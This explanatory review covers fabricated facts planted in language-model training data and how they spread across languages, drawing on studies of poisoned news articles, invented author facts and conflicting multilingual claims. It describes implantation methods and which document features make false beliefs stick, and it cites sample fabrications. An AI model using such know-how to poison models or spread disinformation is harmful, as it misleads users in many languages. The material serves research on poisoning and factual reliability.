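# False facts planted in training data and how they spread and persist across languages in language models

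## What does it mean for a language model to have learned a false fact?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Whatever a model can state about France or photosynthesis comes from a huge collection of text in many languages, most of it from the web. That text includes mistakes, rumours and deliberate lies.

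A fabricated fact is a false claim that someone invents and puts into text later used to train a model. The model may repeat the claim in the language it appeared in, called the source language. It may also repeat the claim when asked in another language, called the query language, in which the claim never appeared. Researchers call this second case cross-lingual transfer. Measuring it requires defining what it means for a model to have learned a claim and how to tell whether it has.

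### How a claim gets into the parameters

Models work on tokens, pieces of text that may be whole words or fragments of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, describe the training procedure. At each position in a text the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares this with the token that really comes next and computes a penalty, the loss:

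loss = −log p(actual next token)

The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold its knowledge, to lower the average loss.

If the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Marseille", training on it raises the probability of "Marseille" after "The capital of France is", just as the true sentence raises the probability of "Paris". The formula has no term for truth, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that basic training of this kind offers no way to enforce it. A false sentence's influence on the model's predictions, relative to that of the true ones, depends mainly on how often it appears and how it is worded.

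Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest, and it runs the procedure above on a corpus that typically holds between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Developers then train the model on questions and commands paired with good responses. This stage, called instruction tuning, turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a further stage, people mark which of two answers they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

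Continued pretraining extends the first stage of training to new text, as if the new documents had been added to the end of the original corpus. Developers use it to update a model or add a language, and it changes what a model can recall. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a version given continued pretraining for Japanese. On one set of questions about Japan, the score rose from 30.7 to 58.3, and on another from 27.5 to 65.5.

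Many experiments with fabricated facts also use continued pretraining, because pretraining a model from scratch for each test would cost far too much. This makes them somewhat less realistic, because the falsehood appears late in training and in concentrated form, whereas a falsehood on the open web is scattered among trillions of other tokens.

### One model, many languages

A multilingual model has a single set of parameters and one shared vocabulary, and developers train it on a mixture of text in all its languages. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, did this with 25 to 400 languages and a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens. They kept English at 40% of the training text, and the English loss of their three-billion-parameter model was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. However, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues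 (2025), in *ATLAS*, a series of 774 training experiments, found that extra languages do raise the loss, though less in larger models.

Because the languages share parameters, training on text in one can change predictions in another. Longpre and colleagues measured this effect by training models on text split equally between two languages and estimating how much text each model needed to match one trained on the target language alone. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages. The study measured text prediction in general, so it doesn't show whether any particular fact transfers between languages.

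The mixture is also very uneven. Most training corpora draw on snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. According to the figures used in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), 41.06% of Common Crawl's text is in English, 5.98% in German, 0.65% in Arabic, 0.053% in Nepali and about 0.0001% in Fijian. Numbers of speakers do not explain these shares, since Arabic has 4.1% of the world's speakers according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Developers have often raised the share of English further. It made up about 90% of the documents for Llama 2, according to Takase and Honda.

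Languages are called high-resource or low-resource depending on how much training text they have, but there is no agreed line between the two. Burkert and colleagues place Korean in their top tier because the major laboratories invest in it, while *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, omits Korean from a list of twenty high-resource languages that includes Greek and Danish. In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) planted fabricated news stories in nine languages. They counted German, French, Simplified Chinese and Russian as high-resource and Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian as low-resource.

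Text in low-resource languages tends to be noisier as well as scarcer, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and models handle these languages less well. Across the languages in *M-GATE*, translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. This uneven ability complicates any test of transfer between languages. If a model trained on a fabricated story in French does not repeat it in Hausa, the story may not have transferred, or the model's Hausa may be too poor to express it.

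### Four causes of a false answer

Suppose a chatbot falsely states that a politician took a bribe. The statement could have four different causes.

The model may have learned the falsehood from its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call this "garbage in, garbage out" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, because large corpora contain many factual errors and models reproduce some of them. Later training stages remove some of these errors, chiefly common misconceptions and well-known conspiracy theories. They are less likely to remove an obscure, made-up claim about a minor politician.

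A model may also state a falsehood it never learned, because it doesn't know the answer and makes a plausible guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), none of which anyone had planted. His birthday is in autumn. Their paper proves a lower bound on such errors for well-calibrated models fresh from pretraining. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even when the data contain no errors. To tell a guess from a learned falsehood, experimenters train a second copy of the model without the false text and compare the answers.

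A chatbot may also repeat a falsehood from a web page it has just fetched. Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software runs a search and adds the results to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. This does not change the model's parameters, so a user whose search returns a different page may get a different answer. Audits of chatbots with web search therefore cannot by themselves show that propaganda has entered a model's parameters.

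Experiments support treating false facts in a model's prompt separately from those in its parameters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts either in its prompt or through further training on 40,000 invented documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The prompted model used the facts in its tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. The trained model usually maintained them, except where they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

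The line between learned facts and statements in the prompt is not perfectly sharp, though. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training can make a model treat statements in its prompt more like learned ones. The results came close to those of separate training for each fact on some tests and fell short on others. Earlier work reviewed in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also found that models' judgments of a statement sometimes depend on whether it occurred in the pretraining data rather than on the premise they were given.

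Finally, a model may state a falsehood because the user asked for it. If a propagandist requests an article about the bribe, the model can write one even if the claim never appeared in its training data. Jurafsky and Martin list disinformation campaigns among the known misuses of language models.

Experiments on planted facts are only about learned falsehoods, but the other three causes can be mistaken for one because each can produce the same sentence.

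Misinformation is false information, whatever its author intended, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. The training loss does not depend on intent, so a reporter's mistake and a propagandist's invention have the same effect on a model's parameters if they appear in the same words and the same number of copies. Intent can still affect what the training data contains, because someone who means to deceive can publish a claim thousands of times in many languages.

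### How to test what a model has learned

The most natural test is to ask the model questions and read its answers. When there are thousands of answers in many languages, researchers use a second model, the judge, to read them. Lu and Koehn put 100 questions about their fabricated stories to each trained model and had GPT-4 decide whether each reply contained the planted falsehood. This method comes closest to what a user would see, but the judge can make errors. Burkert and colleagues warn that judge models are least reliable in low-resource languages, and in their own translation test they avoid the problem by having judges compare only English with English. Refusals also limit what the test measures. When Slocum and colleagues asked about invented events that postdated the model's original training data, the trained model declined to answer about 20% of the time and the unmodified model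 about 50%. The published scores exclude these refusals.

A forced-choice test needs no judge. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) complete a sentence such as "Albert Einstein passed away in ..." with the true answer, Princeton, and with each of four false ones, such as Berlin. They compute the probability the model assigns to each complete sentence, average it over five wordings, and take the highest-scoring candidate as the model's answer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They test true facts, but the method works equally well for fabricated ones.

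A forced-choice test can overstate what a model has learned if the wrong answers are easy to rule out. If the other options for an Iranian poet's birthplace are Oslo, Lima and Toronto, a model can pick the Iranian city just from the sound of the poet's name. Oji and colleagues found that transfer from English to Persian appeared substantially higher when the wrong answers were drawn at random than when they came from the same region or culture.

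A finer measure compares just two answers. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, define the log-likelihood preference as

preference = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

where both probabilities are those the model assigns after the same question. Take the capital of France, one of the items in their data, with invented probabilities. If "Paris" has probability 0.80 and "Marseille" 0.05, the preference is log(0.80/0.05) = log 16 = +2.77. After training on false text, "Paris" might stand at 0.10 and "Marseille" at 0.60, which gives log(0.10/0.60) = −1.79. The sign shows which answer is ahead and the size shows by how much: here the odds went from 16 to 1 for Paris to 6 to 1 against. The measure also picks up movement that a user would never notice. A fall from +2.77 to +0.5 leaves "Paris" in front, but much less securely.

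The preference formula has two weaknesses. First, it ignores every answer except the chosen pair. If "Paris" has probability 0.002 and "Marseille" 0.004, the preference is −0.69, yet the model would almost certainly write something else. Churina and colleagues therefore also sort the generated answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous. Second, the formula can penalize longer answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probability 0.5 each (0.125 in all) scores lower than a single token with probability 0.2. Churina and colleagues use the plain sum, which does little harm because their English answers are mostly one token long. Oji and colleagues divide by length. The choice is more likely to matter in translation, because a name that is one token in English may be several in Urdu or Armenian.

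Perplexity applies the same arithmetic to a whole text and measures how poorly a model predicts it. For a text of n tokens, it is the n-th root of one divided by the text's probability. If a model gives the tokens of a three-token phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If training on the phrase raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity drops to about 1.16. A low perplexity thus suggests that the model was trained on similar text, but clichés and true sentences can also have low perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin caution against comparing the perplexities of models that divide text into tokens differently.

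Researchers often call a model's preference between a true and a false answer a "belief". Churina and colleagues use the word for a learned preference between competing factual alternatives, and say that language models lack cognition in the human sense. Slocum and colleagues apply a stricter test, asking whether an implanted claim carries over into related tasks, whether the model maintains it when challenged, and whether the model's internal activity resembles its activity for true statements. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, even if the prompt doesn't mention cakes.

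These tests can give conflicting results for the same model. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a passage stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

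## Does a fabricated story taught in one language come out in others?

Sometimes it does, but few researchers have tested this directly. *μ²-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for removing unwanted knowledge from multilingual models, cites just two papers to support the claim that such knowledge becomes embedded across languages. One is Lu and Koehn's *Learn and Unlearn* (2025), which used whole news stories in nine languages. Lu and Koehn first posted the work in June 2024 and published it at EMNLP in November 2025. An earlier version, *Every Language Counts* (2024), describes the procedure in detail.

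### Planting a hundred false stories

Lu and Koehn made a false version of each of 100 real news articles by inserting a made-up claim. One article describes "Art in the Age of AI", an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Its false version adds a paragraph claiming that some of the works contain subliminal messages. According to an invented leaked report, the artists' software had inserted hidden symbols and phrases to manipulate viewers, and a heated debate about ethics followed.

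GPT-4 then wrote 100 versions of each real article and 20 of each false one, changing the style and the order of the content but keeping the core information. This produced 10,000 real texts and 2,000 false ones.

The real texts were in English for all nine models. The false texts were in English for one model. For the other eight, the translation program NLLB-200 translated them into one of four high-resource languages, such as German, or one of four low-resource languages, such as Hausa. Lu and Koehn did this to imitate a developer whose filters catch false stories in English but miss them in other languages. The Hausa model, for example, was trained on 100 English texts about the exhibition that didn't mention hidden messages and 20 Hausa texts that described them.

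Each model began as Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta with eight billion parameters. It went through continued pretraining on the 12,000 texts, then instruction tuning on 1,000 English questions and answers, ten for each real article. One question on the museum story is about the exhibition's interactive segment, and the answer describes visitors watching algorithms make art from their input. The instruction tuning drew only on the real articles, so it did not repeat the planted claims. A tenth model, the control, had the same training without any false articles.

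Lu and Koehn wrote 100 questions about the real content and 100 about the planted claims, and GPT-4 translated them all into the other eight languages. In the museum case, the question about real content asks for the exhibition's main focus and key features. The question about the planted claim asks what controversial discovery people made about some of the artworks and how it set off a debate about ethics. A model has repeated the fabrication if it answers that people found hidden messages in the artworks.

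GPT-4 judged each reply. It received the article, the planted claim, the question and the reply, then wrote a short explanation and ended with yes or no. The score for each pair of source and query languages is the number of yes verdicts per 100 questions. With nine languages, there are 81 pairs.

### How often the models repeated the claims

When the models were taught and questioned in the same language, they repeated at least 60 of the 100 planted claims. When the two languages were different but both high-resource, the count was often above 40. When either language was low-resource, the count was lower, typically above 20, according to Lu and Koehn. English was the most effective source language. Claims taught in English came out most often in English, and less often in languages the model handled less well. When claims were taught in another language and the questions were in English,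 the models repeated fewer of them if that language was less similar to English.

The control gave almost no false answers to the same questions, so the other models' false answers must have come from the planted articles.

GPT-4 also graded the replies about the real stories from 1 to 10. The grades were consistently above 7 in high-resource languages and typically above 4 in low-resource ones. Lu and Koehn used these grades mainly to check that training on the false stories had not damaged the models. But the real stories were only in English, so a decent answer about them in Russian or Urdu also shows cross-lingual transfer. Real news seems to transfer between languages by the same mechanism as fabrications.

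Lu and Koehn give conflicting results for Hausa. They write that false stories from every source language produced at least 20 false answers to English questions, but also that stories taught in Hausa produced 82 false answers in Hausa and at most 11 in any other language, which would include English. The Hausa figures are specific and the statement about English is a generalisation, so the generalisation is probably wrong. If so, the Hausa stories mostly stayed in Hausa, and the abstract's claim that fake information can spread "regardless of the language it is in" has much weaker support for Hausa than for German or French.

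Small differences between languages deserve little weight, because each count comes from one trained model and 100 questions. If we treat the questions as a random sample, a count of 20 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 13% to 29%, and a count of 11 with roughly 6% to 19%. A second training run could change the counts further. The gap between 82 and 11 is far too large for such noise to explain, but a ranking of Urdu against Javanese, for example, would be unreliable.

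Lu and Koehn also measured perplexity, which needs no judge. An unmodified Llama 3 had a perplexity of 3.43 on the Armenian text of the false articles. The model trained on Armenian fabrications had 1.09, close to the minimum of 1, so it had nearly memorised the articles. Perplexity on the English text of the same articles fell much less, from 3.92 to 3.30, and some of that drop must come from the 10,000 real English texts, which share much of their content with the false ones. Perplexity on the Hausa text rose from 7.24 to 8.64.

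That comparison is rough because the unmodified model was the chat version of Llama 3, while the main experiment used the plain pretrained version. Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. In the model trained on German fabrications, the perplexity of the German questions and answers about the planted claims fell from 14.65 to 6.94. The perplexity of the Armenian translations fell more, from 16.00 to 3.92, which no simple account of transfer predicts, since none of the false articles were in Armenian.

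### Would it happen in ordinary training?

The experiment shows that transfer can happen. Its percentages are a poor guide to what a real training run would produce, for several reasons.

False text was far more concentrated in this training data than on the open web. A sixth of the training texts were false, and each claim appeared in 20 of them, in a collection covering only 100 stories. But 20 documents per claim is very few compared with experiments that try to make a model hold a false fact firmly. For 25 of its models, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 10,000 synthetic documents to implant one fact in each. Those models had to keep to the fact under pressure, whereas Lu and Koehn's only had to repeat a claim once when asked about it.

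It probably matters less that GPT-4 wrote all the articles. Slocum and colleagues started with poor synthetic documents that had inconsistencies, vague statements and leftover placeholders for names, and had Claude revise different features in turn. Documents that agreed with the invented scenario and stated it clearly implanted it much better. Making them more realistic helped far less, and it made little difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or absent. Lu and Koehn's rewritten articles were uniform in the way that seems to help. Real fabrications often come in contradictory versions, which Slocum and colleagues' results suggest would be harder to implant.

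The wording of the questions probably raises the counts. The museum question presents as fact two details from the false paragraph, a controversial discovery about the artworks and a debate about ethics that followed, so the model only has to supply the hidden messages. The wording cannot have created the effect, because the control was given the same question and almost never produced the planted claim. But a museum visitor who simply asked what the exhibition was about would give the model far fewer cues. Ordinary users might therefore encounter a planted claim much less often than these counts, which measure how often it appears when a question asks for it.

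For the continued pretraining, Lu and Koehn used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains smaller matrices added beside them. At the rank they chose, 1,024, the two matrices added beside a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix hold half as many numbers as that matrix does, so the update had plenty of room to store 100 stories. It matters more that Llama 3 could already handle all nine languages to some degree before it was trained on the false stories, because a model's languages may be less closely connected early in pretraining.

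Every planted story also had a real counterpart in English, repeated 100 times, which may have made transfer into English easier or harder. The Urdu model was trained on English texts that named the museum, the exhibition and its title, so the Urdu fabrication could be linked to those details. But all 100 English texts described the exhibition without any hidden messages, which could have worked against the fabrication. The experiment cannot show whether a story with no English background would transfer, such as a rumour about a village mayor that appears only in Urdu.

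GPT-4 seems to have been an adequate judge. For each pair of source and query languages, people reread ten randomly chosen replies without knowing GPT-4's verdict, and Lu and Koehn found no statistical difference between their judgments and GPT-4's in any language. The readers used translation tools, however, so a reply in garbled Hausa might have misled both them and GPT-4 in the same way.

### Invented facts with exact answers

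Two other groups used question-and-answer pairs to teach models facts invented for the experiments. Neither group was studying disinformation, but their work is relevant here because the facts were false and the models could not answer questions about them before training. The scoring was stricter than in the news experiment because a reply had to match a particular answer, not just convey the gist of a story.

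*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of removing knowledge from language models, so the researchers first had to teach the models something to remove. They used TOFU, an English set of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 imaginary authors, and had a Gemini model translate it into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from China, on each of the five languages and questioned every copy in all five. A smaller model scored the replies by estimating whether two sentences imply each other, and native speakers checked 50 of its results in each language. The scores before any removal, out of 100, were as follows.

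| Language of training | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in German | Asked in Russian | Asked in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Chinese | 8 | 82 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| German | 16 | 12 | 90 | 16 | 7 |
| Russian | 12 | 13 | 5 | 95 | 7 |
| Turkish | 11 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 99 |

The average score is about 92 when the 00question is in the language the fact was taught in and about 10 when it is in another language. Transfer is much lower than Lu and Koehn reported between high-resource languages. English also has no clear advantage as a source, since facts taught in German came out in other languages about as often as facts taught in English. The samples are small, though, because the scores cover only the authors whom Xiang and colleagues later tried to remove. Each of the five random draws had two authors and 40 questions.

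*Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers more languages and uses simpler facts. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions and answers about an imaginary future. For example, the answer to how people track their health in 2048 is "genetic analytics". Google Translate translated them into 16 other languages, from Japanese and French to Zulu, Turkmen and Scottish Gaelic. Before training, neither OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini nor Llama 3.1 8B could answer the questions in any language. GPT-4o reworded the questions for the test so that recalling the exact wording would not be enough.

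After 12 passes through the English pairs, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of the questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. Facts transferred more easily to high-resource languages than to low-resource ones, and more easily among Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, which are closely related. Accuracy was higher when the new facts were in the prompt and the model did not have to recall them from its parameters.

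Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the answers to one or two words and to avoid uncommon names, because these might not translate well. The results may therefore overstate how well fabrications transfer between languages. A typical fabrication is about a particular person, place or company, so the model has to produce the right name in the new language, sometimes in a different script.

They also found that GPT-4o-mini learned more slowly and less accurately in low-resource languages. It took three passes to reach about 80% accuracy in high-resource languages and eight in low-resource ones. Its final accuracy was above 90% in high-resource languages and around 80% in low-resource ones. Some fabrications in low-resource languages may therefore fail to spread because the model never learned them properly. Poor learning cannot explain the Hausa result in the news experiment, where the model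 repeated 82 of the 100 claims in Hausa itself.

### The language of the reply

In a second test, Xiang and colleagues asked the same kind of questions but told the model to reply in the language in which it had learned the facts. Scores rose for all 20 pairs of different languages. When the copy trained in English was asked in German and replied in English, its score rose by 61 points, which would take it from 11 to about 72. The smallest gain was 5 points, for Russian questions to the copy trained in German, and the copy trained in Chinese gained only 10 to 12 points in each language.

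A German question was evidently enough to bring up a fact learned in English, but the model usually could not state that fact in German. Whether this counts as cross-lingual transfer depends on the purpose. The lower score better reflects what German speakers would experience, since they would seldom see the planted fact in a German reply. The higher score is more useful for finding out whether a German question can bring up the fabrication at all.

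Part of the gap between the two experiments may come from scoring, because Lu and Koehn counted a planted claim whatever language the reply was in, and many of their models' replies were in English or in the language of the false articles. The kind of answer probably matters too, since it is easier to convey that artworks contain hidden messages than to reproduce an exact detail of an author's life. The news models were also trained on every claim in 20 different wordings, and the questions put to them contained hints. No one has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. All three experiments found that recall was best in the language of training. Churina and colleagues, who compared English with Russian, also found weaker expression outside the training language.

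### When two languages disagree

Lu and Koehn trained each model on fabrications in a single language. They acknowledge that real-world fake news often appears in several languages at once. They expect that such cases can be broken down into single-language cases, but this may not work if the versions contradict each other.

Wang and colleagues taught a model one answer in a high-resource language and a contradictory answer to the same question in a low-resource one, then asked the question in other languages. For example, a model might learn in English that people in 2048 track their health through genetic analytics, and in Tamil that they use wearable health monitors. Across 70 pairings of ten high-resource and seven low-resource languages, the models generally favoured the answer from the high-resource language. When English conflicted with Turkmen, GPT-4o-mini gave the English answer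 to 90% of the questions asked in Danish, and to an average of 70.2% across query languages.

Neither answer was true or better supported than the other, so the preference came from the languages alone. If a false account of an event circulates in English and an accurate one only in Turkmen, a model trained on similar amounts of both might well repeat the English one to a Danish reader. This is an extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues did not test a truth against a falsehood in this experiment, and the amounts of text are rarely equal in practice.

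Another test used 50 common-sense questions that the models could already answer in most languages. The false answers were blatant, such as that water turns into steam when it freezes. After one pass of training on such answers, GPT-4o-mini still got about 40% of the questions right in English but only about 5% in Turkmen. The false text displaced well-known facts more easily in Turkmen, the language with less training data. Speakers of low-resource languages may therefore be partly protected from fabrications in foreign languages, which seldom reach them in their own, but more exposed to fabrications in the language they use.

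Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put the false answers in the prompt and left the parameters unchanged. The models still tended to answer correctly in high-resource languages, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in Zulu fell from about 80% to 40%.

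## Why do some facts cross between languages and others not?

In experiments with invented facts, transfer ranged from about 10% to above 40%, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show why. Studies of true facts help because researchers can count how often each fact's subject appears in the training text. However, a right answer does not always come from transfer. If a model answers in Persian that Paris is the capital of France, it may have carried the fact over from English, learned it from Persian text, or guessed. Oji and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these possibilities.

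### Deleting the subjects from the Persian text

The experiment started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on about 187 billion tokens of English and no Persian. Pretraining then continued on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with some of the earlier English and code to limit forgetting. The test covers 500 facts of 20 kinds, such as capitals, birthplaces and the makers of software. Of these, 386 are about world-famous subjects and 114 are about subjects from the Persian-speaking world.

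For the main experiment, they deleted every sentence in the Persian corpus that named any of these subjects, in any spelling. The resulting model's training data had no Persian sentence naming Einstein, for instance, so any correct answer it gives about him in Persian should come from English or from a guess. They also trained models on other versions of the Persian text. The table shows how many of the 500 facts each model got right in Persian, first with wrong answers that resemble the right one and then with wrong answers picked at random.

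| Persian training text | Right, similar wrong answers | Right, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 28.0% | 35.2% |

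The model with no Persian scored 26.0%, above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers, so Oji and colleagues treat 26.0% as the floor. Deleting the subjects removed about two-thirds of the full model's lead over this floor. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference, so the drop was not due to having less text.

Deleting only the sentences that named both subject and answer had a much weaker effect. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model pieced the facts together from neighbouring sentences. If so, a model might also learn a fabricated fact after every sentence that states it outright has been deleted.

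The neutral sentences were meant to test whether the model merely lacked the Persian names. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, but in a question-and-answer version of the test the same model scored slightly higher than the one that had never seen the names. It is therefore unclear whether familiarity with a name helps.

The 32.4% figure includes facts that the model never learned in English and so could not transfer. Oji and colleagues therefore split the 500 facts by whether the model got them right in English. Of the 258 it got right, it also got 39.9% right in Persian. Of the rest, it got 24.4% right in Persian, close to the floor.

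The facts the model got right in English might be easier to guess in any language. To check this, the paper makes the same split for the model with no Persian, whose Persian scores were almost equal, at 27.5% and 24.1%. This check is fairly weak, because a model that can't read Persian can't make much use of easy clues in a Persian sentence. A model trained only on the reduced Persian text would be a better comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

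Their paper does not correct for guessing, but a rough correction is easy to add. Suppose that a fraction t of the facts known in English transferred to Persian, and that the model guessed the rest with 24.4% success. Then t + (1 − t) × 0.244 = 0.399, so t is about 0.21. Some of the correct English answers were also lucky guesses, with no knowledge to transfer, and allowing for these raises the estimate to about a quarter. By this estimate, the model could recall in Persian between a fifth and a quarter of the tested facts it had learned in English.

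The choice of wrong answers matters most for the Persian subjects, because their names often give away the answer when the wrong answers are random. With random wrong answers, facts about Persian subjects appeared to transfer better than facts about world-famous ones (55.2% versus 48.7%), but with similar wrong answers they transferred worse (25.0% versus 41.5%).

The low figure for Persian subjects probably reflects how rarely they appear in English. The median world-famous subject appeared 196,000 times in the English text, and the median Persian subject 284 times. Among facts the model got right in English, its Persian score was near the minimum for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and 46% to 51% for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million. Even frequent English mentions were a poor substitute for Persian text. For subjects with 1 million to 10 million English mentions, the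 model trained on the complete Persian corpus scored 82%.

On the Persian subjects, the model got only 21.1% right in English, about chance level. It had hardly learned these facts in English, so there was almost nothing to transfer. The result therefore doesn't establish 1,000 mentions as a threshold for crossing between languages.

The kind of fact mattered too. The full model got 96% right in Persian when asked which country a city is the capital of, and the model without the subjects still got 48%. Every model scored near or below the floor in both languages on places of death.

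### Larger models and more languages

Oji and colleagues studied one pair of languages and a very small model. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested several commercial models in 12 languages in *ECLeKTic*, but had no control over the training text. They made 384 questions from articles that exist in only one of the 12 Wikipedias, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German films, and translated each question into the other 11 languages. They assumed that a subject with an article in only one language rarely comes up online in the others. This is plausible but uncertain, so some of the transfer they found may be facts the models learned directly from text in the other languages.

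Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Pro got right in the source language, it got 65.0% right in the other languages. GPT-4o got 67.0%, and four small open models got between 17% and 40%. The main obstacle was recall. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had the source article in its prompt, still in the original language, the share of cases it got right in both languages rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. Naming the source language in the prompt, without the article, raised the share to 41.4%, so the model had stored some of the missing answers and needed only a cue to recall them.

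Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, told models to work through a question in another language before answering. On the ECLeKTic questions, reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by about 6 points. The gain was about 15 points when the model first considered where the fact came from and then picked a language to reason in. The questions were about true facts, but the same could well be true of fabrications. A model might not repeat a Russian fabrication when asked in English, yet repeat it after reasoning in Russian.

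Goldman and colleagues tested seven versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The share of facts that transferred between languages rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 percentage points. The largest models answered more questions mainly because they could recall more facts in the source language.

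Even this modest rise may overstate the progress. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that a model's transfer score can rise because it answers more reliably in both languages, even if it transfers no better. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in German and half the time in Hindi. It is equally good in both languages, but only half of its correct German answers will have a correct Hindi counterpart, so its transfer score is 50%.

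Bajpai and colleagues instead ask each question ten times in each language and fit a line to the success rates. A slope of 1 means the model does as well in other languages as in the source language. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters scored 61 on the older measure, compared with 53.5 for the 20-billion version, but both had a slope of about 0.82.

The ability to reason now carries over to other languages much more reliably than facts do. In tests of 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, newer models had almost closed the gap between languages in school mathematics and came close to closing it on an exam that mostly requires reasoning. On the ECLeKTic facts, newer models were not clearly better than older ones.

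### Scripts and names

A shared script is also linked to better transfer of facts, but makes little difference in mathematics. In the tests by Bajpai and colleagues, the average slope for ECLeKTic facts was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different scripts. In mathematics, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. Related languages often share a script, which makes the two influences hard to separate, but Indonesian provides some evidence about script alone. It uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to the European languages in ECLeKTic, and Goldman and colleagues found that facts moved between it and those languages about as well as they did among the European languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro's lowest score, 23.5%, was from Portuguese to Japanese.

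Names are probably a large part of the reason. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked 14 open models roughly 800 questions in 13 languages, such as which country Mumbai is in. Llama 3 70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but when asked in Hindi it confused the name with Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil.

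Overall, Llama 3 70B got 2.4% of the questions wrong in the language of the country concerned and 9.9% wrong in other languages, compared with 4.6% and 25.8% for the 8B version. The models also did better in Swahili and Turkish than in other languages that the study classes as low-resource, which Aggarwal and colleagues attribute to the Latin alphabet. These results are weaker evidence about transfer than ECLeKTic, because Mumbai, for example, appears in the training text of many languages, and a name alone often reveals the country.

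If names are an obstacle, facts whose answers look the same in every language should cross more easily. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) came close to testing this in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*. They invented 400 people with Polish names and gave each a year of birth, a year of death and a home in one of 20 Polish cities. They trained models on questions and answers about all 400 in English and about half of them in a second language, then asked about the other half in the second language.

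Llama 3 8B got 47% right in French, 46% in Italian, 28% in Polish, 27% in Chinese and 15% in Japanese. On an older test, where models may also have to translate names, it got between 4.5% and 11% right in the same languages. The tests differ in other ways, so translation may not explain the whole gap. Spelling is also not the only thing that matters, because the model did much worse in Polish than in French even though the names and cities were Polish.

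### Conflicting results on backdoors

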